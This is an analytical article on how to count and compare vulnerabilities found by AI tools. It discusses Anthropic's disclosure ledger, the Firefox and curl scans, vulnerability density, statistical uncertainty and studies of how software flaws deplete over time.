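Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers often apply their own rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgement because nobody has given it expert instructions for rating severity. The two explanations are compatible. It is hard to investigate further because, as Garrity complains, the ledger doesn't include the individual scores behind each rating, such as the score for how easily an attacker could reach the flaw.

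Anthropic's dashboard compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 ledger entries. Claude rated 1,430 of these high or critical, and the firms did the same for 1,373 of those 1,430, or 96%. That is far above May's 62.4%, but the two percentages come from different stages. The May figure covers every high-rated candidate that somebody had assessed, including those that turned out to be false. The ledger is for findings that Anthropic considers worth reporting, and it gives priority to serious ones, so many of the model's mistakes never reach it.

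Garrity also questioned the true positive rate of over 90%, because more findings had dropped out than had led to a fix. In September, the ledger marked 202 findings as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) repeated the objection with 217 fixed, 419 withdrawn and about 1,650 duplicates. Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue.

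Anthropic's definitions undermine most of this argument. A withdrawn entry may be a retracted finding, a flaw that was already known, or a finding whose details Anthropic edited, which gives it a new hash and a new entry. A duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. Neither number counts false alarms, and the duplicates provide little evidence about discoveries by others.

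Duplicates also inflate the totals. They make up more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries in the ledger, and Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November because of them. Anthropic defines candidates as distinct crashes or hypotheses, but two distinct crashes can have the same cause. Both can be real, so the true positive rate stays high even though there is only one flaw to fix. Nobody knows how many of the 37,966 candidates are repeats of this kind.

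Other sources give better evidence that someone else sometimes finds a flaw first. Garrity's September post found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's earlier *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL for which AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Both companies can fairly say that their tool found it, so anyone who adds up their totals will count it twice.

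The number of fixes also depends on the source. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and notes that Anthropic counts 629 patched findings, while only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so the reason for the gap is unclear. The choice of denominator makes even more difference. VulnCheck divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. Dividing 629 patches by the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received gives 12%, about twenty times as much. The second percentage is a fairer measure of what happens to reports, since maintainers can hardly fix flaws they don't know about. Neither is a good measure of the model, because patches also depend on how much time maintainers have. In May, some had even asked Anthropic to slow down.

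Anthropic does not seem to have answered VulnCheck directly. It had not responded to a request for comment by 11 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On its dashboard, though, Anthropic concedes that the number of true positives is only "one proxy for impact" and that the number of patches is a more reliable but lagging one.

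### What to report separately

A single total can't serve all these purposes. Pesoli and colleagues propose a minimum set of figures for every AI-assisted search, and most of the confusion above would disappear if companies published them:

- the number of raw candidates, and how many are left after removing duplicates
- the number of reports that maintainers had to review
- the number of findings that maintainers accepted, with their severities
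- how many of these have a credible attack path, and the evidence for it
- the state of the patches and tests
- the hours that people spent on checking the findings, assessing their impact and reviewing them for the project
- the number of runs, including failed ones, and the time until the first useful finding
- the money and engineering work that went into the search

All three authors have ties to security companies, but nothing on the list favours a particular product. They add that companies can publish these figures as totals for a whole search, without revealing prompts or details that would help attackers.

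The figures are most useful when combined. With Opus 4.6, Mozilla's engineers had to review 5.1 reports per vulnerability and eight per high-severity vulnerability. For open-source projects, Pesoli and colleagues recommend dividing accepted fixes by the hours maintainers spent. Suppose one tool sends 12 reports that take 20 hours to review and lead to ten fixes, while another sends 200 reports that take 100 hours and also lead to ten fixes. The tools have the same total, but the first produces five times as many fixes per hour.

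Much of this information is still missing for the best-known searches:

| | Firefox, Opus 4.6 | Firefox 150, Mythos Preview | curl, May | Anthropic's open-source scan, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw candidates | Not published | Not published | 5 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 112 | None, Mozilla searched its own code | 5 | 5,087 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities by maintainers | 22 | 271 | 1 | Not published |
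| Maintainers' hours | Not published | Not published | "Some hours" | Not published |

Anthropic's scan has by far the largest numbers, but the dashboard doesn't include the total needed to compare it with the others. The count of 3,635 reports that maintainers responded to can't be used instead, because a response can be a rejection.

Projects should also state their rules for accepting vulnerabilities and assigning CVEs, since Mozilla, curl and the Linux developers could count the same 60 bugs very differently. If people have checked only some of the candidates, the company should explain how it chose them. If it chose them at random, readers can estimate how many of the rest are real.

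## Does dividing by lines of code make the counts comparable?

Firefox has about a hundred times as much code as curl, so it would be surprising if it didn't also have more flaws. The usual correction is to divide by size. In 2005, Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, introduced vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of source code. They modelled it on defect density, which software engineers already used to decide whether a program was ready for release. They distinguished three versions, where V is the number of all vulnerabilities in a program, K the number that people know about, and S the size in thousands of lines:

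**density = V / S**

**known density = K / S**

**residual density = (V − K) / S**

Nobody knows V, the total number of vulnerabilities in a system, so every published figure is a known density, which counts only the vulnerabilities found so far. The risk to users comes mainly from the residual density, which counts the rest. As people find and fix flaws, the known density rises and the residual density falls, so a high known density can be a sign of careless programming or of a thorough search. Alhazmi and colleagues faced this ambiguity with Windows NT 4.0, a server system whose known density was about three times that of Windows 95. They suggested that more of its code dealt with the outside world, but also that people had probably tested it more thoroughly.

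Dividing both sides of the four-factor formula by size shows how much the correction can achieve:

**expected count / lines = latent vulnerabilities per line × share of the code searched × detection probability × share accepted as vulnerabilities**

Dividing by lines of code does not remove the last three factors. It corrects only for size, and only if the number of latent vulnerabilities grows in proportion to size. Alhazmi and colleagues recommended density for comparing programs in the same category, such as two operating systems or two web servers. A browser and a file-transfer library are in different categories.

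### Which lines count?

The May scan of curl covered the 178,000 lines in the two directories that contain the program and its library, but not the tests. One vulnerability in 178,000 lines is 0.0056 per thousand lines.

Published counts of Firefox's lines of code vary widely. The Linux distributor Debian lists 7.4 million lines of C++, 6.8 million of JavaScript and 3.8 million of C in the source package, and smaller languages bring the total to 20.6 million. This list has no entry for Rust or HTML. Open Hub, a site that measures open-source projects, counts 32.7 million lines of code, including 3.9 million of Rust and 4.5 million of HTML. Comments and blank lines raise that total to 44.7 million. Another Open Hub page counts only 2.3 million lines, 5% of them C++, so it can't cover the whole browser. The software company KDAB cites 21 million for 2020, from Mozilla's blog.

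With a round 20 million lines, the 271 bugs come to 0.014 per thousand lines, so the 271-fold gap between the two scans shrinks to about 2.4-fold. Other choices give different answers:

| Lines counted for Firefox | Millions | Bugs per thousand lines | Multiple of curl's 0.0056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest published total | 2.3 | 0.120 | 21 |
| C and C++ only | 11.2 | 0.024 | 4.3 |
| C, C++ and Rust | 15.6 | 0.017 | 3.1 |
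| Round figure | 20 | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| All code, including HTML | 32.7 | 0.0083 | 1.5 |
| Code, comments and blank lines | 44.7 | 0.0061 | 1.1 |

The bug count and the line count should cover the same code, and the rule for what to include should be the same for both programs. curl's line count leaves out its tests, so Firefox's should too, and a good part of Firefox's JavaScript and HTML is probably test material. Firefox's source code also includes libraries that other people wrote. Mozilla fixes security bugs in them, so their lines belong in the total. curl relies on encryption libraries that other projects maintain, and its figures include neither their lines nor their flaws.

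One could also divide by only the lines that the model searched. For curl, these might be the 64,000 lines that it read closely, which gives 0.016 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. Firefox would have the same density if Mozilla had searched 17.3 million lines (271 × 64,000). Mozilla doesn't say how many it searched, but it pointed the system at chosen files and functions, so the real number is probably far lower and Firefox's density far higher. The curl figure is also questionable, because the accepted vulnerability came from a later phase of the scan that also covered other files.

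### A year instead of a scan

A single scan found only a small share of the vulnerabilities that people found in either program in 2026. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year by 17 November. They came from many people and tools. The code had by then grown to 185,000 lines, so the density was 0.44 confirmed vulnerabilities per thousand lines.

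The stack.watch page *Mozilla Firefox Open source web browser* lists 929 CVE entries for Firefox in 2026, up to about 10 November. That is 0.046 per thousand lines of code, about a ninth of curl's density, so dividing by lines of code reverses the order of the two projects.

Since some of those entries cover many bugs, 929 is too low. The three large entries for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs, and counting these separately raises the total to 1,242, or 0.062 per thousand lines. curl's density is still seven times as high. Other releases had grouped entries too, so the true total must be even higher, but Firefox would need about 8,760 vulnerabilities to match curl's density. Mozilla fixed 423 in April, a volume it called unprecedented. Even at that pace, it would have fixed only about 4,400 from January to early November. If only C and C++ lines are counted, curl's density is still four times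 Firefox's.

The Firefox total mixes two ways of counting. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) announced in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds itself, instead of grouping them. Firefox 159 had 167 CVE entries, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), whereas Firefox 150 had 41 entries for a much larger number of bugs. Some of the rise from 189 entries in 2025 to 929 in 2026 therefore comes from the change in counting. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

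### Counting high-severity flaws only

If only high-severity flaws count, the spring scans found 180 in Firefox, or 0.009 per thousand lines, and none in curl.

Over the whole year, curl published one such flaw. In October, Stenberg announced an early release because of it and noted that curl had published only two others with that rating since 2021 (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). It was a use-after-free in uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol that handles several transfers over one connection (Stenberg, *A UAF turned RCE*, 2026). One flaw in 185,000 lines is 0.0054 per thousand.

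No full-year count of high-severity bugs is available for Firefox, but three batches give a minimum of 302: 14 in Anthropic's early scan, 180 among the Mythos Preview bugs in Firefox 150, and 108 in Firefox 159. That is 0.015 per thousand lines, nearly three times curl's figure, so the order reverses again. High-severity bugs made up between 64% and 66% of each batch. If about 65% of the 1,242 were high-severity, there would be roughly 810, or 0.040 per thousand lines, more than seven times curl's figure.

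This second reversal arises largely because curl and Mozilla rate severity differently. curl's *CVEs*, the project's list of published flaws, includes four other use-after-free bugs from June and September 2026, all rated Low. Mozilla normally rates a use-after-free high. curl classifies 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities as C mistakes, which are mostly memory errors. If all 14 counted as high, curl would have 0.076 high-severity vulnerabilities per thousand lines, almost twice the estimate for Firefox. That may be an overestimate, because Mozilla lowers the rating when the victim has to do something unusual.

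| What counts | Firefox, per thousand lines | curl, per thousand lines | Higher density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds of one model in spring | 0.014 | 0.0056 | Firefox, 2.4 times |
| All vulnerabilities in 2026 to mid-November | At least 0.062 | 0.44 | curl, up to 7 times |
| High severity in 2026, each project's own scale | About 0.040 | 0.0054 | Firefox, 7 times |
| High severity in 2026, all of curl's C mistakes rated high | About 0.040 | 0.076 | curl, 1.9 times |

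Anyone who wants to show that either program is the worse one can find a suitable row.

### How precise is a count of one?

The 2.4-fold difference between the spring scans has another weakness, which is that curl's figure depends on a single vulnerability. Suppose that searches like the one in May find λ vulnerabilities on average. If finds occur independently and at a constant average rate, the number in any one search follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding exactly k is:

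**P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!**

The usual 95% interval leaves out values of λ that would make the observed count too surprising. For a count of one, it starts at 0.025, where the chance of finding at least one vulnerability is 2.5%, and ends at 5.57, where the chance of finding one or none is 2.5%. Dividing by curl's 178 thousand lines gives a range of 0.00014 to 0.031 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, so the upper end is 220 times the lower.

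The same method gives a range of 240 to 305 for Firefox's 271 bugs, or 0.012 to 0.015 per thousand lines at 20 million lines. That range fits inside curl's. A 95% interval for the ratio of Firefox's density to curl's runs from about 0.43 to 96, so the scans are compatible with anything from curl having more than twice Firefox's density to Firefox having almost a hundred times curl's.

Even the Poisson interval understates the true uncertainty, because real finds are not independent. Once a model has recognised one kind of mistake, it often finds similar ones. All five candidates in curl's May report were related to earlier flaws, and Mozilla mentions fixing several high-severity bugs in its XSLT code. Ozment tested the independence assumption in a dissertation on the operating system OpenBSD. Even after Ozment had merged clearly related discoveries into single events, some types of discovery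 still depended on each other, so Ozment decided not to fit a standard discovery model to the data.

The interval also covers only chance variation between repeats of the same kind of search. It does not account for a different harness, a more patient operator or a stricter security team, which could easily matter more.

For the full year, chance is much less of a problem. The interval for the count of 81 is 64 to 101, or 0.35 to 0.54 per thousand lines, far above any plausible figure for Firefox. The comparison of high-severity flaws again depends on a count of one. The interval for that count reaches 0.030 per thousand lines, which is twice the minimum for Firefox but below the Firefox estimate of 0.040.

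### Do flaws grow in proportion to size?

Density is a fair correction for size only if a program with twice as much code tends to have twice as many flaws. The figures that Alhazmi and colleagues collected in early 2005 give little support to this assumption:

| System | Lines (millions) | Known vulnerabilities | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 15 | 50 | 0.0033 |
| Windows 98 | 18 | 66 | 0.0037 |
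| Windows NT 4.0 | 16 | 179 | 0.0112 |
| Windows 2000 | 35 | 170 | 0.0049 |
| Windows XP | 40 | 88 | 0.0022 |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 17 | 118 | 0.0069 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | 30 | 164 | 0.0055 |

Windows 95 and NT 4.0 were almost the same size, but NT had more than three times as many known vulnerabilities. Windows XP was the largest of the seven systems but had fewer than half as many as NT. Across all seven, the correlation between size and known vulnerabilities is only 0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems.

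Alhazmi and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that density is a useful measure because its values fall within a limited range and are closer together for similar products. The two versions of Red Hat Linux have similar densities, for example, as do Windows 95 and 98. But versions of the same system share much of their code, so we would expect their densities to be similar. The researchers also warned against using known density alone to compare Windows with Linux, and attributed Windows XP's low density to its recent release, since people had not yet found many of its flaws.

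To see what this means for Firefox and curl, suppose that the number of flaws grows as a power of size:

**flaws = constant × lines^b**

Ordinary density assumes that b is 1. The move from Windows 95 to 98 gives a b of about 1.5, the move from Red Hat 6.2 to 7.1 about 0.6, and the move from NT to Windows 2000 slightly less than zero. These aren't good estimates, because the newer versions had been in use for less time and much of the code that Microsoft added to Windows 2000 did not deal with external access. But they show how much a comparison can depend on b. At 20 million lines, Firefox is 112 times as large as curl. If b is 1.5, we would expect Firefox to have about 1,200 times as many flaws, so 271 times as many would be a very good result. If b is 0.6, we would expect only 17 times as many, and the same result would make Firefox look 16 times worse than curl.

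The assumption matters less for programs of similar size. If one program is 20% larger than the other, their expected bug counts differ by 12% when b is 0.6 and by 31% when b is 1.5, and the gap between those figures is small compared with the other uncertainties in these counts. Density is unlikely to work well when one program is a hundred times larger than the other.

### Language and function

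The programming language affects both the number of flaws and the number of lines. Stenberg judges that a memory-safe language such as Rust would most likely have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities (17.3%), the ones that came from using C.

Two such versions now exist, and AI agents wrote at least the more recent one. By Stenberg's count, the agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. If the new version had those 67 vulnerabilities and no new ones, the number of vulnerabilities would have fallen by 17%, but the density would have fallen by 55%, from 0.44 to 0.20 per thousand lines. Most of the drop in density would come from using more lines to do the same job.

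Conventions for what counts as a bug also differ between languages. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, objects to comparing CVE numbers across these languages because people treat potential memory errors differently in them, especially in libraries. Rust programmers generally consider a library faulty if any ordinary use of it could corrupt memory, even if no existing program uses it that way. In C, the same problem often counts as the caller's mistake. Firefox contains several million lines of Rust, so this affects part of its total but none of curl's.

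One remedy is to count only the kinds of flaw that both programs can have. Walden, Doyle and colleagues compared eleven Java web applications with fourteen PHP ones by counting four types of vulnerability common to both languages and dividing by code size. For Firefox and curl, memory errors would be the natural choice. The May scan found none in curl, while most of the 180 high-severity bugs in Firefox were presumably memory errors, since these normally get that rating. Over the whole year, however, curl's 14 C mistakes come to 0.076 per thousand lines, and Firefox would need about 1,500 memory errors to match that rate. It may well have had fewer, but Mozilla has not published the figure.

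This method removes a source of unfairness, but it ignores more than four-fifths of curl's vulnerabilities, including the kind that Mythos Preview found. It also can't correct for differences in what the programs do. A browser runs programs from any website its user visits, and JavaScript gives an attacker fine control over when the browser allocates and releases memory. curl mostly carries out transfers that its user or another program has requested. A line in Firefox's JavaScript engine is therefore more exposed to attack than a line that prints curl's help text.

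### Entry points and changed lines

Dividing by the number of places where an attacker can supply input would account for exposure more directly. This works well in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues on OSS-Fuzz projects, where Mythos Preview produced crashes of the two mildest grades 8.5 times per hundred entry points and Opus 4.6 fewer than four times. Every entry point received one attempt, so the denominator measures search effort as well as exposure, and untouched code behind an entry point does not affect the rate.

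The entry points of Firefox and curl are much harder to count. curl supports more than two dozen protocols, which an application can combine with the library's many options. Stenberg describes the number of possible combinations as almost infinite in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts. Recent AI reports often depend on combinations that nobody is likely to use. In Firefox, the count depends on how much the attacker already controls. An attacker attempting a sandbox escape already controls the web page's process, so every message from that process to the rest of the browser is an entry point, but an ordinary web attacker can't send those messages directly. Two careful people could get totals that differ by a factor of a hundred.

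Changed lines are easier to count because projects record every change. For each version of OpenBSD, Ozment calculated how many vulnerabilities people had found per unit of code added or altered. This measure makes sense because programmers introduce flaws when they write or change code, so a large program that hardly changes gets few new ones.

For curl, dividing by existing lines gives a CVE rate about four times as high as dividing by all lines written, including rewrites. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that curl's developers have written and rewritten each line 4.14 times on average, which implies that they wrote about 730,000 lines to produce the 176,000 that existed in May. The project had published 188 CVEs by then, or 1.07 per thousand existing lines and 0.26 per thousand lines written. The same calculation for Firefox would require an equally long record of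 its changes and a count of its vulnerabilities without the grouped entries.

curl's CVE list also gives the version in which each flaw first appeared. Of the 21 most recent entries in early September, ten first appeared in version 8, a series that began in 2023, whereas curl dates from 1998. Recent changes may therefore produce more than their share of flaws, which would be a reason to divide by changed lines instead of total lines. But people may also have searched the newer code harder. The plan for the Mythos Preview scan, for example, was to do this for everything from the last 90 days.

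## How much do age, fuzzing and earlier audits explain?

Dividing by lines of code gives the same weight to code that people have tested for twenty years and to code that nobody has ever checked. Yet every search that leads to fixes leaves fewer flaws for the next one. Suppose that a codebase starts with V flaws, that successive searches detect shares d₁, d₂ and so on of the flaws still there, and that the maintainers fix everything the searches find. The number left is then:

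**residual pool = V × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …**

Take two codebases of equal size, each with 200 flaws at the start. Nobody has searched one of them. The other has had three searches that each removed 60% of the remaining flaws, which leaves 200 × 0.4³ = 12.8. A strong model detects half of the flaws in any code it examines and a weak model detects a fifth, so they can expect these results:

| Expected finds | Unsearched code (200 flaws) | Code searched three times (12.8 flaws) |
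|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 100 | 6.4 |
| Weak model | 40 | 2.6 |

The weak model on the unsearched code finds six times as many flaws as the strong model on the searched code. Using vulnerability density instead of raw counts doesn't correct this comparison, because the two codebases are the same size.

### Easy flaws go first

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that 100 of the 200 are easy and 100 hard, and each search removes 90% of the easy ones but only 30% of the hard ones. The first search still removes 60% of the total, but the second removes only 38% of what is left and the third 31%. After three searches, 34 flaws remain instead of 13, nearly all of them hard.

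Searched code therefore separates weak models from strong ones much more clearly, although the numbers are small. If the weak model finds 40% of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones, it finds 40 flaws in the unsearched code and almost none in the searched code. A strong model that finds half of each kind finds 100 in the unsearched code and 17 in the searched code. Stenberg's disappointment with Mythos Preview rested on similar reasoning.

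Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the slowdown with a power law, in which the rate of discovery after t weeks is:

**rate = C × t^(−α)**

C sets the initial rate, and α sets how steeply it falls. From earlier experiments, Lohn and Jackson take an α between 2 and 4 for a simple fuzzer that makes random changes to its inputs, and about 0.4 for all the participants in a bug bounty programme combined. When α is above 1, the total number of bugs found can never pass a fixed limit. One fuzzer spent 18 days on FFmpeg and found 400 distinct crashes, which their method converts to about 36 separate bugs. If α is 3, their value of C implies a limit of about 43, so the fuzzer had already found most of the bugs it could find.

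With an α below 1, the total number of vulnerabilities found keeps growing. Lohn and Jackson put C at about 6 for the bounty hunters, leaving out the first week of a programme, which often brings a surge of reports. That gives a total of 10 × T^0.6 after T weeks, or 10 after one week, 107 after a year and 426 after ten years. At ten years, the hunters would still be finding a new vulnerability about every two weeks. Lohn and Jackson point out that the real supply is finite, but they saw no sign that people were close to exhausting it.

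Both C and α depend on the searcher as well as the software. A high C can mean bad code or skilled searchers, and a steep fall can mean that a tool has run out of the kinds of flaw it can find. A tool that looks for other kinds starts its own curve, which would explain how Firefox could still have a large backlog in 2026 after years of fuzzing. The power law is also uncertain. *Software Security Economics* tested it on vulnerability fixes from three projects, including Mozilla's. The time between fixes tended to grow, but only very roughly. It did not follow a power law, and there was no evidence that the rate of fixes fell.

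### Does code run out of flaws?

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether software runs out of vulnerabilities as it ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla followed four program versions from their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. A public database listed between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities for each. A released version gains no new code, so if its supply of flaws is running out, people should find fewer each quarter. Rescorla found no significant decline in any of the four. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

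Rescorla then pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities that had usable dates. This exaggerates depletion, because programs released during the study can't have very old flaws. Even so, half of a set of vulnerabilities would take around 2.5 years to be found (the paper later gives 3.5 years). Severe vulnerabilities ran out slightly more slowly than the rest.

Rescorla found no clear decline, but claimed only that the data could not rule out a constant rate. For FreeBSD, the fitted line fell by 0.3 vulnerabilities per quarter, which is steep for a system that averaged about three. With only 39 vulnerabilities, though, that drop could easily be due to chance.

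Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority, and they dated each flaw by reading earlier versions of the source code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in version 2.3, the first version studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. The decline was still slow, as the first half of the 87 took more than two and a half years to be reported. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated an earlier and faster decline from less data.

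OpenBSD also shows that many flaws can survive an audit. Its developers, who knew the code well, had audited it extensively before version 2.2 and repaired numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them. The 87 flaws are some of those they missed.

Neither study could measure search effort. Rescorla's only indicator of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he was trying to explain. If twice as many people search a pool half as large, the count stays the same, so a steady count does not rule out depletion. A falling count can equally mean that bug hunters lost interest in old code.

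Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They traced 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox back to the releases that introduced them. For any date, they could then count the flaws already in the code that people found later. These averaged 3.9 per million lines in OpenBSD and 46 in Firefox. Both figures tended to fall over time, but the density of flaws in newly written code fluctuated without a clear trend. The researchers conclude that both programs become more secure with time, although today's programmers don't necessarily write safer code.

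The fall is probably exaggerated, since recent releases look better partly because people have had less time to find their flaws, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The 20-year-old XSLT bug that Mozilla fixed in 2026 was presumably in every Firefox release they studied, but it could not appear in their count. The bug also casts doubt on their comparison of Firefox and OpenBSD at the same age, in which Firefox had almost ten times OpenBSD's density for most of the first nine years, because they count Firefox's age from version 4.0 in 2011, when some of its code was already several years old.

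Reports of old flaws rose in 2026, which seems at first to contradict the idea of depletion. Lbath and colleagues dated the vulnerable code, where they could, for entries in the CVE list of 31 October. From July to October, people reported high- and critical-severity flaws at least ten years old between 6 and 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of this increase followed the rise in all CVEs, but the share of old flaws among the dated entries also grew, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The dated entries are a lopsided sample, with most of the entries for the Linux kernel, whose developers assign CVE numbers to almost any fix that might affect security, but only 2 to 3% of the others.

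Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has finished searching the existing code. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that flaws are running out in the code they could date. But discoveries can surge even as flaws start to run out, if the tools suddenly improve. Suppose a codebase has 200 flaws and a year's searches find 10% of them, or 20. A new tool then finds 60% of the remaining flaws each year, which is 108 of 180 in its first year and 43 of 72 in its second. Anyone who saw only the first two of these three years would think the supply of flaws was growing.

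Earlier searches had clearly not found all of curl's vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview arrived in May. The project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and twelve were already waiting for a release in late May. Some of the later ones may have been in new code, but earlier bug-finding alone is a poor explanation for why Mythos Preview's report had only one accepted flaw.

### How long flaws survive

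Studies can also measure how long a flaw existed before it was found or fixed. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) did this for 549 patched Android vulnerabilities. It dated each flaw by the age of the code that the fix changed, giving a minimum and a maximum because that code may have been written at different times. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a large study by Li and Paxson, which took the median time for each project and then the median of those medians. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) used the lists of affected versions in security advisories. That probably makes flaws look older than they are, because advisories often list every version up to the fixed one.

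| Source | Software | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Firefox | 308 days (median) |
| Li and Paxson | Many projects | 438 days (median of medians) |
| Shi and colleagues | OpenBSD, 1998 to 2020 | 477 days (median) |
| *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* | Android | 883 to 1,350 days (mean) |
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD, flaws already in version 2.3 | At least 961 days (median) |
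| *2020 State of the Octoverse* | Open-source packages | About four years |

These lifetimes are a bad guide to how many flaws are left. They include only flaws that somebody has found, so a thorough hunt for old flaws raises the average. If a project has found ten flaws that were each a year old, and a new tool then finds ten that are each 15 years old, the average rises from one year to eight, even though the code has become safer. Firefox has the shortest lifetime in the table but a much higher density of flaws than OpenBSD.

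Google's figures for Android offer some indirect evidence about code age. According to Lbath and colleagues, who cite Google's posts from 2024 and 2025, memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. They treat this as evidence for using memory-safe languages, mainly in new code. If most of the old C and C++ stayed in place, the fall suggests that old code yields fewer memory errors over time once programmers stop adding new ones. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of vulnerability became more common, so these percentages don't show how quickly flaws disappear as code ages.

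### Old code and tested code

Age alone doesn't remove flaws. It gives people more time to search for them, but they may spend that time elsewhere. Mozilla's published reports include the 20-year-old XSLT bug and the 15-year-old bug in a form element. They also include a bug in the browser's support for garbage-collected objects in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web pages. This feature is only a few years old, and researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed its code extensively, but the compiler could still skip the step that fills in a new object's contents. Mozilla said an attacker might have been able to use this to read and write arbitrary memory.

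One reason for such gaps is that a fuzzer may never run the flawed code. In 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep, which Google Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind, found a flaw in the database engine SQLite. A function was written for column numbers from zero upwards, but SQLite uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier, so a one-line query on that identifier could make the function write outside an array. The fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz tested SQLite, but its version lacked the extension that contained the function. A second fuzzing setup used an older copy of the function, which didn't have the flaw.

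The researchers then tried to find the flaw again with AFL, a widely used fuzzer. They gave it the right build and checked that its sample inputs contained the necessary keywords. After 150 hours of processor time, it had not triggered the flaw. Code coverage, the share of the code that the test inputs run, did not help either, presumably because harmless queries run the same lines. The researchers thought that years of use on SQLite had brought AFL to "a natural saturation point". They conceded that AFL is poorly suited to text formats such as SQL, and that a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as their agent.

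Fuzzers also struggle when several programs or processes have to interact in a particular way. Mozilla calls sandbox escapes notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing. The test for one sent thousands of certificate fingerprints to the browser's main process, which lengthened the brief moment when two operations could interfere. Another bug appeared only after a user chose a colour. A test can't normally automate that choice, so the model changed the colour picker to imitate it.

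Some flaws don't make the program crash. In one of Mozilla's examples, a web page's process could ask the main process to decode a wallpaper image. This worked as intended, but an attacker who already controlled the web page's process and knew of a bug in the image decoder could use the request to escape the sandbox. Finding the problem requires asking whether the main process should trust that image. The curl flaw in May didn't cause a crash either, because curl kept running after it reused the wrong connection. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, AI tools can also check code for platforms on which the project can't run its other analysers, and notice when a comment contradicts the code or the code contradicts a protocol's specification.

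Years of fuzzing therefore mostly remove errors that cause crashes, in code the fuzzer builds and reaches, with inputs it is likely to produce. The long fuzzing histories of Firefox and curl probably explain few of the differences in logic errors and sandbox escapes.

### Hardening

Programmers can also make a whole class of flaw harmless without finding each one. Firefox's frozen template objects, for example, blocked Mythos Preview's attempts to escape the sandbox. In the depletion model, such a change removes a group of flaws from V, and unlike a search, it also covers mistakes programmers have not made yet.

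curl's limits on buffers, numbers and server responses have a similar effect. Other checks guard against overflows when curl copies memory and against mistakes in the templates it uses to format text. These defences still let some mistakes through, since 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 came from using C.

Hardening can have flaws of its own. Firefox runs some third-party libraries inside RLBox, a barrier within a single process. One of the bugs Mozilla published allowed an escape from RLBox through a gap in the code that checks values leaving it.

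Other defences reduce the harm flaws can cause but not the number of flaws. OpenBSD's developers added protection for the stack, a part of memory that attackers often try to overwrite, and made the location of allocated memory unpredictable. Ozment and Schechter left these improvements out of their analysis because they had no unbiased way to rate severity. They warn that their counts therefore probably understate how much safer OpenBSD became.

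### New code refills the pool

The depletion formula also leaves out the flaws that programmers add. Suppose they add 20 a year, and each year's searches then find 60% of all the flaws in the code. After a few years, about 13 flaws remain after each round of searching, and people find 20 a year. If the searches find only 30%, about 47 eventually remain after each round, but people still find 20 a year. In the long run, the number of flaws found each year equals the number added, so a steady annual count is a better measure of how fast programmers introduce flaws than of how many are left.

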